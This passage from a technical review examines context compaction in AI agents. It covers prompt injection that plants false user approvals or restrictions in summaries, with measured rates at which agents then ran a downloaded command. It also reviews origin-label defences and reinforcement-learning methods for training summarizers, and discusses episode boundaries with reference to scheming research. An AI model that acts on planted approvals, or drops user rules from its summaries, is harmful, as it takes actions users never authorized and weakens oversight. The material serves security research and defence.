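A false approval had the same effect as a real one. In sessions of about 26,000 tokens, the agent ran the command after Pi's summaries in all five runs, whether the approval was planted or came from the user. At about 263,000 tokens, it did so in two runs out of five for each kind. Because the rate also fell for real approvals, the drop doesn't mean that the agent had noticed the forgery. In longer sessions the approval was one line among many, and the agent was more cautious about the command itself.

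Dabirsiaghi also ran the complete Pi program with a scripted user. Before compaction, the agent inspected the command and refused to run it. After compaction, it ran the command in three of six sessions with planted text and in none of five without. In one recorded session, the summary kept every security concern the agent had raised but left out its refusal and added that the user had approved the command. Six sessions with one model are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the difference from the control sessions is consistent with the larger experiments.

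Agents can follow planted restrictions, not only planted permissions. Dabirsiaghi gave agents a summary with an instruction to leave certain files alone, then a task that required editing one of those files. The agents planned to avoid the file in 98% of cases when the user had set the restriction, 92% when it came from planted text, and 6% when there was no restriction. These figures measure the agents' written plans, not their edits.

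Genuine rules tend to disappear over repeated compactions, but the planted claim was more durable. In each of 54 test sequences of five consecutive compactions, the claim was either in all five summaries or in none. A harness that keeps false claims out of the first summary may therefore prevent most of the later damage.

### Repetition and apparent importance

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) lists compaction as one of four ways outside text gets into agents' long-term memory. It observes that compaction prompts typically don't ask the summarizer to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. Without that separation, a summarizer that takes repetition as a sign of importance may keep a claim because it appears in several documents, even if one person wrote all of them.

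In tests of OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model gpt-oss-120b, planted text that used repetition reached long-term memory in 45.1% of cases for OpenClaw and 85.2% for Hermes. Once in memory, the text influenced a later session in 11.3% of cases for OpenClaw and 69.9% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall share of cases in which planted text influenced a later session, about 5% for OpenClaw and 60% for Hermes. Hermes stores information more readily and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw uses its memory only when the agent searches it.

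These rates don't show how much repetition contributed, since the study has no version of the same cases without it. Dabirsiaghi varied only the repetition, in five runs per design, and found that it made the agent less likely to act on the planted text. The agent ran the command in two of five runs with one planted approval and in none with four copies. The approval reached the summary every time, but the summarizer mentioned the repeated version less prominently, perhaps because it treated the copies as boilerplate.

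The results are compatible if repetition helps a claim to get into the summary but doesn't always give it a prominent place there.

### Summaries and optional memory stores

Many agents also have a memory that outlasts the session, such as a file of notes about the user and the project. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with such files. In early trials, they found it hard to get the agents to overwrite the files using outside text. When the researchers put harmful instructions directly into the files, the instructions affected the agents both immediately and in later sessions. Success varied widely with the model and the attacker's goal.

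An agent has to decide to write to a memory file, the harness can ask the user first, and the user can read the file afterwards. Compaction offers fewer chances to intervene. Every sufficiently long session needs it, the summarizer reads everything in the context, including every web page and file, and the summary replaces the context without anyone approving its individual claims. Dabirsiaghi concludes from this that all long-running agents are exposed, not only those with a memory feature.

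This overstates the difference somewhat, because a harness can check a summary before using it, and four of his nine harnesses already avoid the flaw he found. A false claim in a memory file can also affect every session that loads the file, whereas one in a summary normally lasts only until the session ends. Some agents have both problems because they save notes to long-term memory when they compact, which is the route Dash and colleagues tested.

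### Labels of origin

A harness can prevent the flaw that Dabirsiaghi found by keeping messages separate until the summarizer has read them. It can also check the finished summary, because it still has the user's real messages. Dabirsiaghi wrote a program that tests whether each claim attributed to the user resembles something the user wrote more closely than it resembles outside text. If it does not, the program marks the claim as having no known author. The program caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly marked 2% of 324 legitimate claims. A simpler version that required an exact match caught nearly all the false attributions but rejected at least 72% of the legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase. Nobody had yet tried to write text that evades the check, so 77% is probably a best case.

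Instructions to the summarizer helped less. Gemini CLI's prompt includes a rule to ignore instructions that appear in the history, but a summarizer can ignore an instruction and still record the wrong person as its author. When Dabirsiaghi combined this prompt with the less secure way of passing on the conversation, the rule lowered the rate of false attributions by 7 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model, but the rate was still between 46% and 62%.

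Screening outside text before the agent reads it also has limits. Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors of planted instructions. The best caught 67.7% of the attacks overall and 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts. They recommend recording the origin of each entry when the agent stores it, but they did not test this. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a design for a database of agents' records, would link each stored memory to the passages that support it. If a passage changed, the database could then identify which memories to recheck.

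In Min and Chen's assessment of the summary entries in their study, entries with a source were correct only slightly more often than those without one (92.2% versus 90.6%). Their method of deleting unsourced entries would probably have left the error about A1 and A2 in place, since both results had appeared in the terminal. The method also deletes useful entries. In one task it removed a correct note that a text message should go only to newly registered people, and MiniMax-M3 then failed in two of three runs.

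### Confirmed and unconfirmed results

Labeling results by how certain they are would address the killed script problem more directly. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* recommends that the harness keep each command's exit code with its output. If the code signals a failure, the harness should either check the saved files or mark the results as unconfirmed. The paper does not test this, but trying it would take little work because the harness already has the exit codes and can read them without the model's judgment.

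Exit codes can't help with guesses, because guesses don't come from commands. The summarizer would have to separate its own confirmed statements from unconfirmed ones, and premature commitment is a failure of that same judgment. A separate judge may be more dependable. When Min and Chen had the summarizing model judge its own entries, the agent was less consistent than with no check in three of four settings. When they sent the same requests five times, the summarizing model changed its verdict on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for the separate decision model.

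### Rereading the transcript

If the harness saves the full transcript, it would still show that the script had stopped early, or that an approval came from a web page. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent had to report ten facts after many compactions. None of them appeared in 106 of its 108 summaries, including the first. The agent still reported all ten by searching the harness's saved session files with shell commands, although the prompts banned this in every phase of the task.

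That agent had a clear reason to search because it had facts to find. A false statement leaves no gap in the summary, so the agent has no particular reason to look anything up. This may partly explain why saved histories did not improve on ordinary summaries in the tests by Salle and colleagues. A harness could instead require the agent to check the evidence before certain steps, such as using a result in a calculation or running a downloaded program.

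Saved work can help in the same way, because an agent can compare a summary with a file it has edited. In CompAct-Bench, agents completed 86.9% of the coding tasks in which they had edited a file before the compaction, and 53.0% of the others. The tasks with earlier edits were also further along, though, so checking can't explain the whole difference.

### Checking actions against the request

If the harness keeps the user's original request word for word, the agent can check the summary's version of the task against it. In the habit-log task, when Min and Chen removed the mistaken decision from the summary, the agent went back to the user's wording, changed the answer to no and succeeded in all three runs.

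Before an important action, the harness could also look for the user's permission in the real messages. It must do this check itself, or use a model that has not read the summary, because the agent may already believe that the user agreed. In one of Dabirsiaghi's live sessions, the agent refused to run the command but still referred to the false approval as a fact. An agent less careful about the command would have had no reason to refuse.

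Comparing the agent's actions with the user's messages won't catch every error. The user never explicitly asked for A1 and A2 to be correct, and a harness that searched the messages for permission would have found nothing wrong with using them. The comparison also needs all of the user's messages, since a later one may have changed the request. Limits that the harness enforces itself still apply when the comparison misses an error. For example, Codex's default sandbox has no network access, so it would have blocked the download in Dabirsiaghi's tests.

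## Training a model to write its own summaries

Better prompts, pinned rules and checks on the finished summary don't change the model itself, but training can change how it writes summaries and works from them. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max for this but did not explain how in its announcement, so most of the public evidence comes from research groups that train open models.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, tested how much a better summarizer could help an agent. The open model GLM-4.7-Flash worked on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and only the model that wrote the summaries changed. The agent solved 50.5% of the tasks with its own summaries, 49.0% with those of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 55.5% with those of Qwen3.5-27B. The runs averaged about one compaction each, so the differences came from roughly one summary per task. The 5-point gain from using Qwen3.5-27B is ten tasks,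 and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs for this test, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

### Execution segments and summary segments

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens from high-scoring attempts more likely. For a long agent task, this score, called the reward, is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it comes only at the end. The trainer converts it into an advantage for each token, which is positive if the run went better than expected and negative if it went worse.

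Without compaction, a run is one long text. With compaction, it falls into pieces. Write I for the task instructions, E for a stretch of work and S for a summary. A run with *n* compactions is the sequence

E₀, S₁, E₁, S₂, E₂, …, Sₙ, Eₙ

It has *n* + 1 execution segments and *n* summary segments, and the model wrote each of them with a different context in view:

- E₀ follows I.
- Sₖ follows everything in the context at the end of Eₖ₋₁, plus an instruction to summarize.
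- Eₖ follows I, Sₖ and any recent turns that the harness keeps.

The trainer must compute each token's probability given the context the model had when it wrote that token. An action that was likely after a summary may be unlikely after the full history, so training with the wrong context would teach the model about a situation it was never in. A run with three compactions therefore becomes up to seven separate training examples.

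In its simplest form, the trainer tries to increase

J = sum over trained tokens of A(token) × log π(token | visible context)

where A is the advantage and π is the probability that the model gives the token in that context. (The methods below use versions that also limit how far one update can go.) Tool output is not in the sum, because the model did not write it. The methods differ mainly in whether the sum includes the summary tokens, and in how the advantage in an early segment depends on what happens in later ones.

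### Sharing the final result among segments

*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an early approach that first appeared in 2025, used web-search agents limited to 32,000 tokens of context. Whenever an agent neared the limit, a separate 30-billion-parameter model summarized its context, and the agent restarted from the question and the summary. The summarizer was trained to imitate more than 9,000 summaries written by a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Reinforcement learning was then used to train only the agent.

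The agent attempts each question several times, and the trainer compares the attempts with one another. For run *g*,

A(g) = (R(g) − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Every segment of the run receives the same advantage, A(g). If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of the agent's tokens gets an advantage of about +1.7 in a successful run and −0.6 in a failed one. Early work therefore gets credit for a success several compactions later, even though Wu and colleagues call each segment an individual training episode. Before the agent was trained, summarization improved results by an average of 4.5% compared with letting the context keep growing, and training added a further 8.2%. These averages cover three search benchmarks, with agents of 30 billion parameters or fewer.

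In SUPO, which Lu and colleagues also published in 2025, the agent writes its own summaries, and the trainer adds their tokens to the sum with the same A(g) as the rest of the run. Two later groups used this design as a baseline for their own methods, and its gains varied by benchmark. In the CompactionRL study, the baseline raised GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, from 59.8% to 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified and left it at 21.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) used it to train the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, which improved from 40.7% to 58.2% on BrowseComp-Plus but only from 45.8% to 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

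A shared advantage is a noisy signal of a summary's value, which becomes apparent only later. If a run contains two good summaries and one that loses a crucial file path, all three get the same negative advantage. Training can separate the good summaries from the bad one only by averaging over many runs.

CompactionRL replaces the comparison between attempts with a critic, a second model that estimates the expected reward from the current context. With a critic, one attempt per task is enough. Runs that compact vary widely in length, so comparing a group of attempts means waiting for the slowest one while the model that produced the others goes out of date.

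Let V(i) be the critic's estimate at token *i* of a segment and r(i) the reward there. The standard calculation is

δ(i) = r(i) + γV(i + 1) − V(i)

A_local(i) = δ(i) + γλδ(i + 1) + (γλ)²δ(i + 2) + …, up to the end of the segment

Here γ and λ are numbers up to 1 that reduce the influence of more distant events. Each segment has its own copy of the final reward at its last token. Used alone, this would make the end of the task look equally close to every segment, so CompactionRL applies a further discount:

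A(i) = (γλ)^N × A_local(i)

N is the number of trained tokens in all later segments. If γλ were 0.9999, a segment followed by 10,000 trained tokens would keep 37% of its local advantage, and one followed by 30,000 would keep 5%. Removing this correction lowered GLM-4.5-Air's score after training from 66.4% to 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 26.2% to 22.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Li and colleagues describe the formula as an approximation. It passes only the final reward back to earlier segments. An exact calculation would also pass back the critic's estimates from later segments, but then the trainer could not process segments in parallel. The discount also gives earlier summaries a weaker training signal, although more of the run depends on them.

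Another remedy is to try several continuations of the same run. In Pan, Pei and colleagues' *ContextPilot* (2026), the agent edits its own context with tools that delete, summarize or fold away parts of the history. The trainer branches off new continuations at the edits that look most consequential, judging by how much they changed the length of the context and the model's uncertainty. The reward for the work up to an edit is then

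R(edit) = average of R over all complete runs that pass through the edit

If three of four continuations succeed, the edit scores 0.75. With only one continuation, it would score 1 or 0, depending on which of the four was run. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Pan and colleagues' agent built on Qwen3-8B from 65.8% to 69.4% across four benchmarks. That gain comes from the training as a whole, not from branching alone. The base models had at most 14 billion parameters.

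### Runs with many segments

Compaction also affects how much each run counts in an update. Suppose run A finishes in 4,000 tokens without compacting. Run B writes 12,000 tokens, in four execution segments of 2,700 tokens each and three summaries of 400 tokens each. The table shows how three ways of averaging divide the weight between the two runs.

| What counts equally | Run A | Run B | Share of B's summaries in the total |
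|---|---|---|---|
| Every segment | 12.5% | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Every token in the batch | 25% | 75% | 7.5% |
| Every run, and every token within a run | 50% | 50% | 5% |

If segments count equally, run B has seven times the weight of run A only because it compacted three times. ReSum's objective also weights segments equally, dividing by their total number, but it has no summary segments to include.

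CompactionRL gives every token in the batch equal weight, which was the more important of the two corrections the researchers tested. Without it, GLM-4.5-Air scored 60.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, about the same as before any training.

The third scheme appears in RECAP and in the work of Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, who trained search agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Their agent writes its own summaries, but the trainer leaves the summary tokens out of the sum, both when the agent writes them and when they reappear in the next context. For segment *k* of run *i*,

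A(i, k) = (L(i, k) / L(i)) × A(i)

where L counts the trained tokens in the segment and in the whole run, and A(i) is the advantage that all segments of the run share. Averaging within a segment divides by L(i, k), which the factor cancels, so each trained token ends up with weight 1/L(i).

Before reinforcement learning, the 9B model scored 55.5% on BrowseComp. Training without compaction lowered this to 47.0%, since long searches often outgrew the context window. Training with compaction brought the score to 55.0%, and the full method raised it to 61.6%. Results on the Chinese version of the benchmark followed the same pattern. The full method also changed how the trainer limits each update, so its weighting may not account for all of the final gain.

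*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, that summaries can get too little training signal. If every token counts equally and summaries make up 10% of the tokens, they supply only about 10% of the signal, although everything the agent does afterwards depends on them. FoldAct therefore computes separate losses for summary tokens and action tokens and adds them. Summaries also have their own reward, which is +0.2 if the agent used the summary and the task succeeded, and −0.2 if it wrote a summary when it had no information to summarize.

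The experiments do not isolate the effect of separate losses. CompactionRL's results show that giving short segments extra weight can do harm, but averaging over segments also gives extra weight to runs that compact often, which separate losses need not do. The right weight for summaries is therefore still unknown.

### What training on the summary tokens adds

Glasseek's gains show that an agent can learn to work from its own summaries without being trained to write them. CompactionRL's main experiment measures the effect of also training the summary tokens. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three evaluations. The 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash worked with 64,000 tokens of context, and GLM-4.5-Air with 80,000.

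| Training, and whether the test used compaction | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no compaction | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| None, compaction | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL without summary tokens, compaction | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
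| Full CompactionRL, compaction | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the improvement came without training on the summary tokens. Training on them added only 1.5 and 1.9 points for the two models, which is close to the variation between evaluations. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it added 7.8 and 4.5 points, and without it neither model improved by more than half a point. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent never saw a summary, made GLM-4.7-Flash worse at working with compaction than it was before training.

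The summaries became longer and more detailed during training when the sum included summary tokens, and shorter when it did not. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored summaries from 79 tasks on a scale of 0 to 5. Summaries from CompactionRL averaged 3.52, and those from ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 3.30. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.42, so the improvement may be small. Scores between 0 and 2 made up 11.9% of the total for CompactionRL and 22.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

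Poor summaries tended to misdiagnose a failed test, record a temporary debugging choice as the final solution, or declare the task complete too early. In one case, the ordinary model's summary gave an old database failure as the current test status, although a later test run had succeeded. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed. CompactionRL's summary recorded which attempts to write a file had failed, how they had corrupted it, and why the task was unfinished. The agent recovered the file and completed the change.

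With trained summaries, keeping recent turns made little difference. GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.0% when the harness kept none and 66.4% when it kept two. Min and colleagues, by contrast, found that folding the newest exchanges into a summary strongly changed an untrained agent's next action. The measures differ, though, since an agent can take a different next step and still solve the task.

Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air without compaction in a 160,000-token window. That model reached 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified, below the 66.4% that CompactionRL reached with up to three compactions at 80,000 tokens. But the CompactionRL model scored 61.8% when it worked in the 160,000-token window without compaction, so part of what it learned helps only when the harness compacts. Z.AI has since used the method to train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model, but the study includes no comparison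 for that model.

### Training collapse

Shao and colleagues argue that in training on summaries, one bad update can lead to another. Ordinary reinforcement learning, they say, assumes that observations come from an environment that does not change with the model. Summaries break this assumption because the model writes part of what it will read next. If an update makes the summaries worse, the model works from worse contexts and earns less reward, and the next update learns from those poorer runs.

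This feedback is less unusual than claimed, because an agent's actions always affect what it sees next. For example, a coding agent that edits a file will later read its own edit. But the feedback could well be stronger with summaries, because a summary replaces most of the context at once and a bad one can affect every later action.

FoldAct's remedy is a consistency loss. For each token that the agent wrote after a summary, the trainer also computes the model's predictions with the complete history in view, and penalizes the difference:

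L_consistency = sum over turns of KL(π(· | compressed context) ‖ π(· | complete history))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The evidence for the collapse is one pair of training runs with Qwen-2.5-7B. Without the consistency loss, the model began producing long, repetitive text after about 50 steps, and training collapsed at step 173. With the loss, training remained stable. The rate of exactly correct answers was also higher with the loss on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts (29.5% versus 26.7%), but slightly lower on PopQA (29.0% versus 29.2%).

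The loss slows training because the trainer must reprocess the complete history. A training step took about 934 seconds with the loss and 98 seconds without it, even though the trainer used only about half the turns of each run to save time. Collapse also does not always occur without the loss. CompactionRL trained on summaries for 100 and 180 steps without such a term, and further training runs with two random seeds gave similar scores.

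### Comparing behavior with and without the full context

RECAP uses almost the same comparison to judge the summary itself. It assumes that a good summary leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. After a compaction, the agent continues from the summary until the next compaction or the end of the task. The trainer then calculates how likely the same model would have been to write the same tokens if it still had the full pre-compaction context. This takes no additional runs.

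For each token, let p be its probability after the summary and q its probability with the full context. The distortion D is the average of log(p/q) over the tokens of the segment, an estimate of the KL divergence. The advantages are

summary token: A_task + w × (−D − b)

action token in the next segment: A_task + w × log(q/p)

A_task is the group advantage, as in SUPO, and w sets the weight of the new signal. The baseline b is the average of −D at the same compaction in other attempts at the task, so a summary gains from the new signal only if it distorts behavior less than the others do on average.

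Suppose the agent wrote two tokens after a summary. The first had p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, so its signal is log 3, or about +1.1, and training makes it more likely. The second had p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, so its signal is −log 4, or about −1.4, and training makes it less likely. The distortion is (−log 3 + log 4)/2, or about 0.14, so the summary's reward is about −0.14 before the baseline is subtracted.

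Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token context and tested the two signals separately. The first row of the table is the SUPO-style baseline.

| Added signal | BrowseComp-Plus accuracy | Summary length there | SWE-bench Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 1,146 | 46.8% |
| Distortion reward for summaries only | 56.7% | 1,788 | 47.9% |
| Correction of later actions only | 60.3% | 468 | 47.1% |
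| Both | 62.8% | 709 | 51.1% |

Together, the signals brought the model close to the 63.8% it reached on BrowseComp-Plus after training with a 128,000-token window and no compaction. On SWE-bench Verified, the long-window model remained ahead with 55.5%. Rewarding only low distortion did little, and on BrowseComp-Plus it made summaries longer without making the agent more accurate.

The gain on coding tasks also depends heavily on w. The researchers tried four values, and two of them gave 46.3% and 46.5%, slightly below the baseline. They chose the value that gave 51.1% because the model solved 44 of 100 validation tasks with it, one more than with the next best value. On BrowseComp-Plus, all four values beat the baseline.

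Using the full context as the standard has a weakness. A summary that kept an agent from giving up early, as in Xia and colleagues' search tests, would count as distorting the agent's behavior, and only the task reward would favor it.

RECAP's comparison also extends only to the next compaction. At the second compaction, the "full" context already contains the first summary. If the first summary dropped an instruction that the agent did not need in the next segment, neither comparison detects the loss. FoldAct compares with the complete history, so the instruction would still count later, but the trainer must process that whole history.

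The next table puts the methods side by side. "Shared" means that every segment receives the same advantage from the final result.

| Method | Summary writer | Reinforcement learning on summary tokens? | How later reward reaches earlier segments | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSum | Separate 30B model | No | Shared | Up to 30B |
| SUPO, as others re-ran it | The agent | Yes | Shared | 4B and 106B |
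| Glasseek | The agent | No | Shared, scaled by segment length | 4B and 9B |
| CompactionRL | The agent | Yes | Copy of the final reward, discounted by later tokens | 30B and 106B |
| FoldAct | The agent | Yes, with a separate loss | Bonus for summaries in successful runs | 7B |
| RECAP | The agent | Yes | Shared; distortion stops at the next compaction | 4B |

Most of these models are small, and all are open. An untrained 4B model has far more to learn about summarizing than a frontier model such as GPT-5.4, so the same training could improve the frontier model less.

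All six methods mainly reward task success, which may not penalize the losses that matter most to users, such as the dropped rules in Salle and colleagues' study. If the tests pass, a summary that dropped "do not delete anything without asking" earns full reward. CompactionRL's summaries scored higher for preserving requirements (4.00 against 3.67), but the tasks contain only requirements that help to solve them. Training on success alone would probably not teach a model to keep a rule that makes the task harder.

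### Rebuilding the history from the summary

A third training signal is whether another model can recover the history from the summary. This test requires neither a task result nor the agent's behavior. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a separate summarizer with only 2 billion parameters.

1. The trainer takes a stretch of old history and divides it into blocks of about 512 tokens.
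2. The summarizer writes a summary of the whole stretch.
3. The trainer hides a random half of the blocks.
4. A 9-billion-parameter model, which does not change during training, tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary, the visible blocks and the rest of the context.
5. A third model judges how much of each block the reconstruction recovered (recall) and how much of the reconstruction is correct (precision).

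The reward for summary S is

R(S) = average over hidden blocks of (recall + precision) − c × length of S / maximum length

The last term stops the summarizer from copying the history, and c sets its strength. The trainer compares eight summaries of the same history, as ReSum compares runs. There is no run to complete, so the trainer can compute the reward as soon as the summary is finished and does not have to pass credit back across segments.

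Zhang and colleagues tested the summarizer mainly with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent and compaction at 32,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy, from 0 to 1, on the search benchmark DeepSearchQA and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Summaries | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None, full history | 0.52 | 63% |
| Agent's own | 0.44 | 56% |
| 2B model, prompt only | 0.29 | 51% |
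| 2B model, trained on a judge's rating of each summary | 0.41 | 54% |
| 2B model, trained on reconstruction (SumOne) | 0.48 | 59% |

Training on reconstruction worked better than training on a judge's direct rating of each summary. SumOne also worked with agents it had not trained with, including commercial ones. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 74% of tasks with SumOne's summaries and 66% with its own, while GPT-6 Luna solved 58% with SumOne's and 54% with its own. Both agents did better with their full histories than with either kind of summary.

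The savings are harder to judge. By the researchers' figures, a SWE-bench task costs $0.071 with SumOne and $0.286 with the full history. SumOne's cost is therefore about 25% of the full-history cost, although their text gives 58%. They also ignored discounts for cached input. Since an agent with its full history rereads mostly cached text, the real saving would be smaller.

A reconstruction reward credits a summary for each part of the history in proportion to its length. A block of tool output can fill 512 tokens, while a user's instruction to leave a file alone takes ten, so a summarizer could omit every such instruction and lose very little reward. SumOne keeps the original task and the system instructions outside the text it compresses, so this risk applies to rules that the user adds later.

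## Whether a compacted session is one episode or several

Researchers who train agents with compaction cut each long run into segments but disagree on what to call them. Wu and colleagues write that summaries split a run into "multiple episodes", while Pang and colleagues describe the segments as fragments of a single rollout, meaning one complete attempt at a task. The distinction affects training because return stops accumulating at the end of an episode. If the episode covers the whole session, training rewards the model for results that may lie many context windows ahead, which matters to developers who want to limit how far ahead a model optimizes.

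### Compaction as a memory write

Much of what a language model writes becomes part of its later input, because the harness keeps the model's messages in the context. During compaction, the harness also removes earlier messages and replaces them with a summary the model wrote. Li and colleagues note in their work on CompactionRL that this summary determines what information is available for every later action.

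Compaction is a memory write because the model stores a text and then relies on it in place of the original, but it is a limited kind of memory. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, distinguish between changing an agent's behavior through its weights, as training does, and through its context, as prompts, retrieved notes and scratchpads do. An agent that only collects notes has the same weights after a thousand sessions as it had before the first. They compare such an agent to a person who writes lessons in a diary and benefits from them only when rereading it.

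They also calculate what this costs. Suppose a field has *k* concepts and a rule for combining any two of them, which gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose also that a model with fixed weights can work out an unseen pair from examples in its context with an accuracy of at most *a*. To reach an overall accuracy of *t*, a store of past examples then needs at least

(t − a) / (1 − a) × k(k − 1)/2

entries. With 100 concepts, a = 0.5 and t = 0.9, that is 0.8 × 4,950 = 3,960 examples. A model that learns the rule in its weights may need far fewer, because the number depends on how complex the rule is and not on how many pairs there are. The result no longer applies if the model can use the rule from its context accurately enough, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and a summary can simply state the rule. They also have not tested the comparison on frontier models with equal computing power.

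A compaction summary is a memo that the model reads later, and writing it does not change the model's weights. The model can acquire a lasting habit of writing good summaries only when training updates those weights, so whether a compacted session counts as one episode or several is mainly a question about training.

### How a summary differs from a memory store

A compaction summary differs from a long-term memory store in how it reaches the model and how long it lasts. The files a coding agent edits also carry information forward, although their main purpose is the work itself.

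| | Compaction summary | Searchable memory store | Edited work files |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it reaches the model | The harness places it in the context | A search retrieves some entries | The agent opens a file |
| How much the model reads | All of it, at once | The entries that match | The parts it opens |
| Whether the agent can skip it | No | Often | Yes |
| How long it usually lasts | Until the next compaction or the end of the session | Across sessions | As long as the project |
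| What happens to the original messages | They leave the context | They stay for now | They stay for now |

The categories overlap in places. Claude Code reloads its project instruction file after every compaction, so the model has to read that file as well as the summary. But in general, a poor note in a store has an effect only if a search finds it, while every call until the next compaction includes the whole summary.

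Edited files link the segments even if the summary is empty. Salle and colleagues think this is why coding agents can compact many times with little loss. A trainer who wants to treat two segments as separate would therefore have to account for the files as well as the summary. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* that some systems may also link segments by carrying over internal states that the model computed while it could still see the removed text.

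### One episode with a lossy state

A compacted session can be seen as a single episode because the task continues through compaction. The files, the user's request and the clock do not reset, and the only reward often comes at the end. An agent working from a summary has incomplete information about its environment, like a robot with a poor sensor. Reinforcement learning can handle such agents without ending the episode whenever they lose information.

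In a small experiment at Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025, *MONA*) had a model rewrite a loan application and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. This is very like a compaction, since the model's own text replaced the original, but they count both steps as one episode.

Several training methods do the same with real compactions. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter open model trained on tool-use tasks in OpenClaw and Hermes sessions. The model wrote its own summaries as its 128,000-token context budget ran low, and every segment received the same reward from the end of the task, with no separate reward for summary quality. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a coding agent that decides when to compact as well as writing the summary. The decision, the summary and everything the agent does afterwards receive the same signal, which depends only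 on whether the task succeeded.

The problem with this position is that trainers choose whether segments share a reward, and some have chosen differently. *Traverse* (2026) trains web-search agents only on the final segment of each run. It argues that a failed run may contain useful evidence in its early segments and go wrong only in the last one, so penalizing all of them equally gives a noisy signal. The last segment gives a cleaner signal because it is closest to the reward. For the user, a session in this system is still one task with one result. But the early segments get no direct training, so a summary at the end of one gets no reward even when the final answer is right.

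"Lossy state" is also too mild a term, because a summary can add a decision that nobody made as well as omit or blur information the way a poor sensor does. The model that reads the summary is usually the one that wrote it. These differences don't make compaction the end of an episode, but when a model writes its own summaries, training on the whole run can affect both how it acts on them and what it writes in them.

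### Several linked episodes

The alternative is to treat each segment as a separate episode, because the model starts it with the task and a summary but no access to the earlier reasoning. Codex's local compaction presents the summary as the work of "another language model". Wu and colleagues call each segment an "individual training episode", with the question and the latest summary as its input and the following work as its output. In their system a separate model writes the summaries, so the agent continues from notes it didn't write.

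The segments of a compacted session would be separate episodes in the usual sense if each had a fresh start and its own return. But each segment after the first begins with the summary and files left by the previous one, and segments rarely have their own return. Even Wu and colleagues, who call each segment an episode, assign the same final result to all of them, so that early segments get credit for collecting information that makes a good summary. That would make little sense if the episode ended with the segment, so their "episode" is better understood as a unit of training data.

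Codex's note is an instruction to the model about how to treat the summary, and its wording would be the same whatever the trainers had rewarded. Compaction also differs from a handover between workers, who learn separately, so the one who writes the notes may never find out whether they helped. When the same model writes and reads the summary, a single weight update changes how it does both.

Each segment would be its own episode if the trainer scored each segment alone. Zhang and colleagues come close to this with SumOne, which rewards a summarizer as soon as another model has tried to rebuild the history from its summary. Later events in the task don't affect this reward, so each summary is a separate episode for that summarizer.

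### The span that training rewards

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long study of whether models might fake good behavior in training to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that the trainer chooses to treat as an episode and reward at its end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with one user. An incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about the consequences. For a consequence to fall within that period, it must happen before an update to the model, and the update must depend on it. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months but not longer, because no update responds to anything after 1 July.

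The unit a trainer calls an episode may not match the span over which training gives a model incentives. For example, language models learn from text by predicting one token at a time, so a trainer could call each prediction an episode. But training also rewards computation that helps predict later tokens, so the incentives extend beyond each prediction.

For a compacted session, the test is whether a different result in a later segment would change the update to an earlier one.

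| Method | Do later results affect training on earlier actions? | Do they affect training on the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| ReSum (Wu and colleagues) | Yes | No, a separate model learned by imitation |
| Glasseek (Pang and colleagues) | Yes | No, the trainer leaves its tokens out |
| CompactionRL (Li and colleagues) | Yes, less with distance | Yes, less with distance |
| *AutoCompact* and *Occamy-1.0* | Yes | Yes |
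| *Traverse* | No, except in the final segment | No |
| SumOne (Zhang and colleagues) | The trainer leaves the agent unchanged | No |

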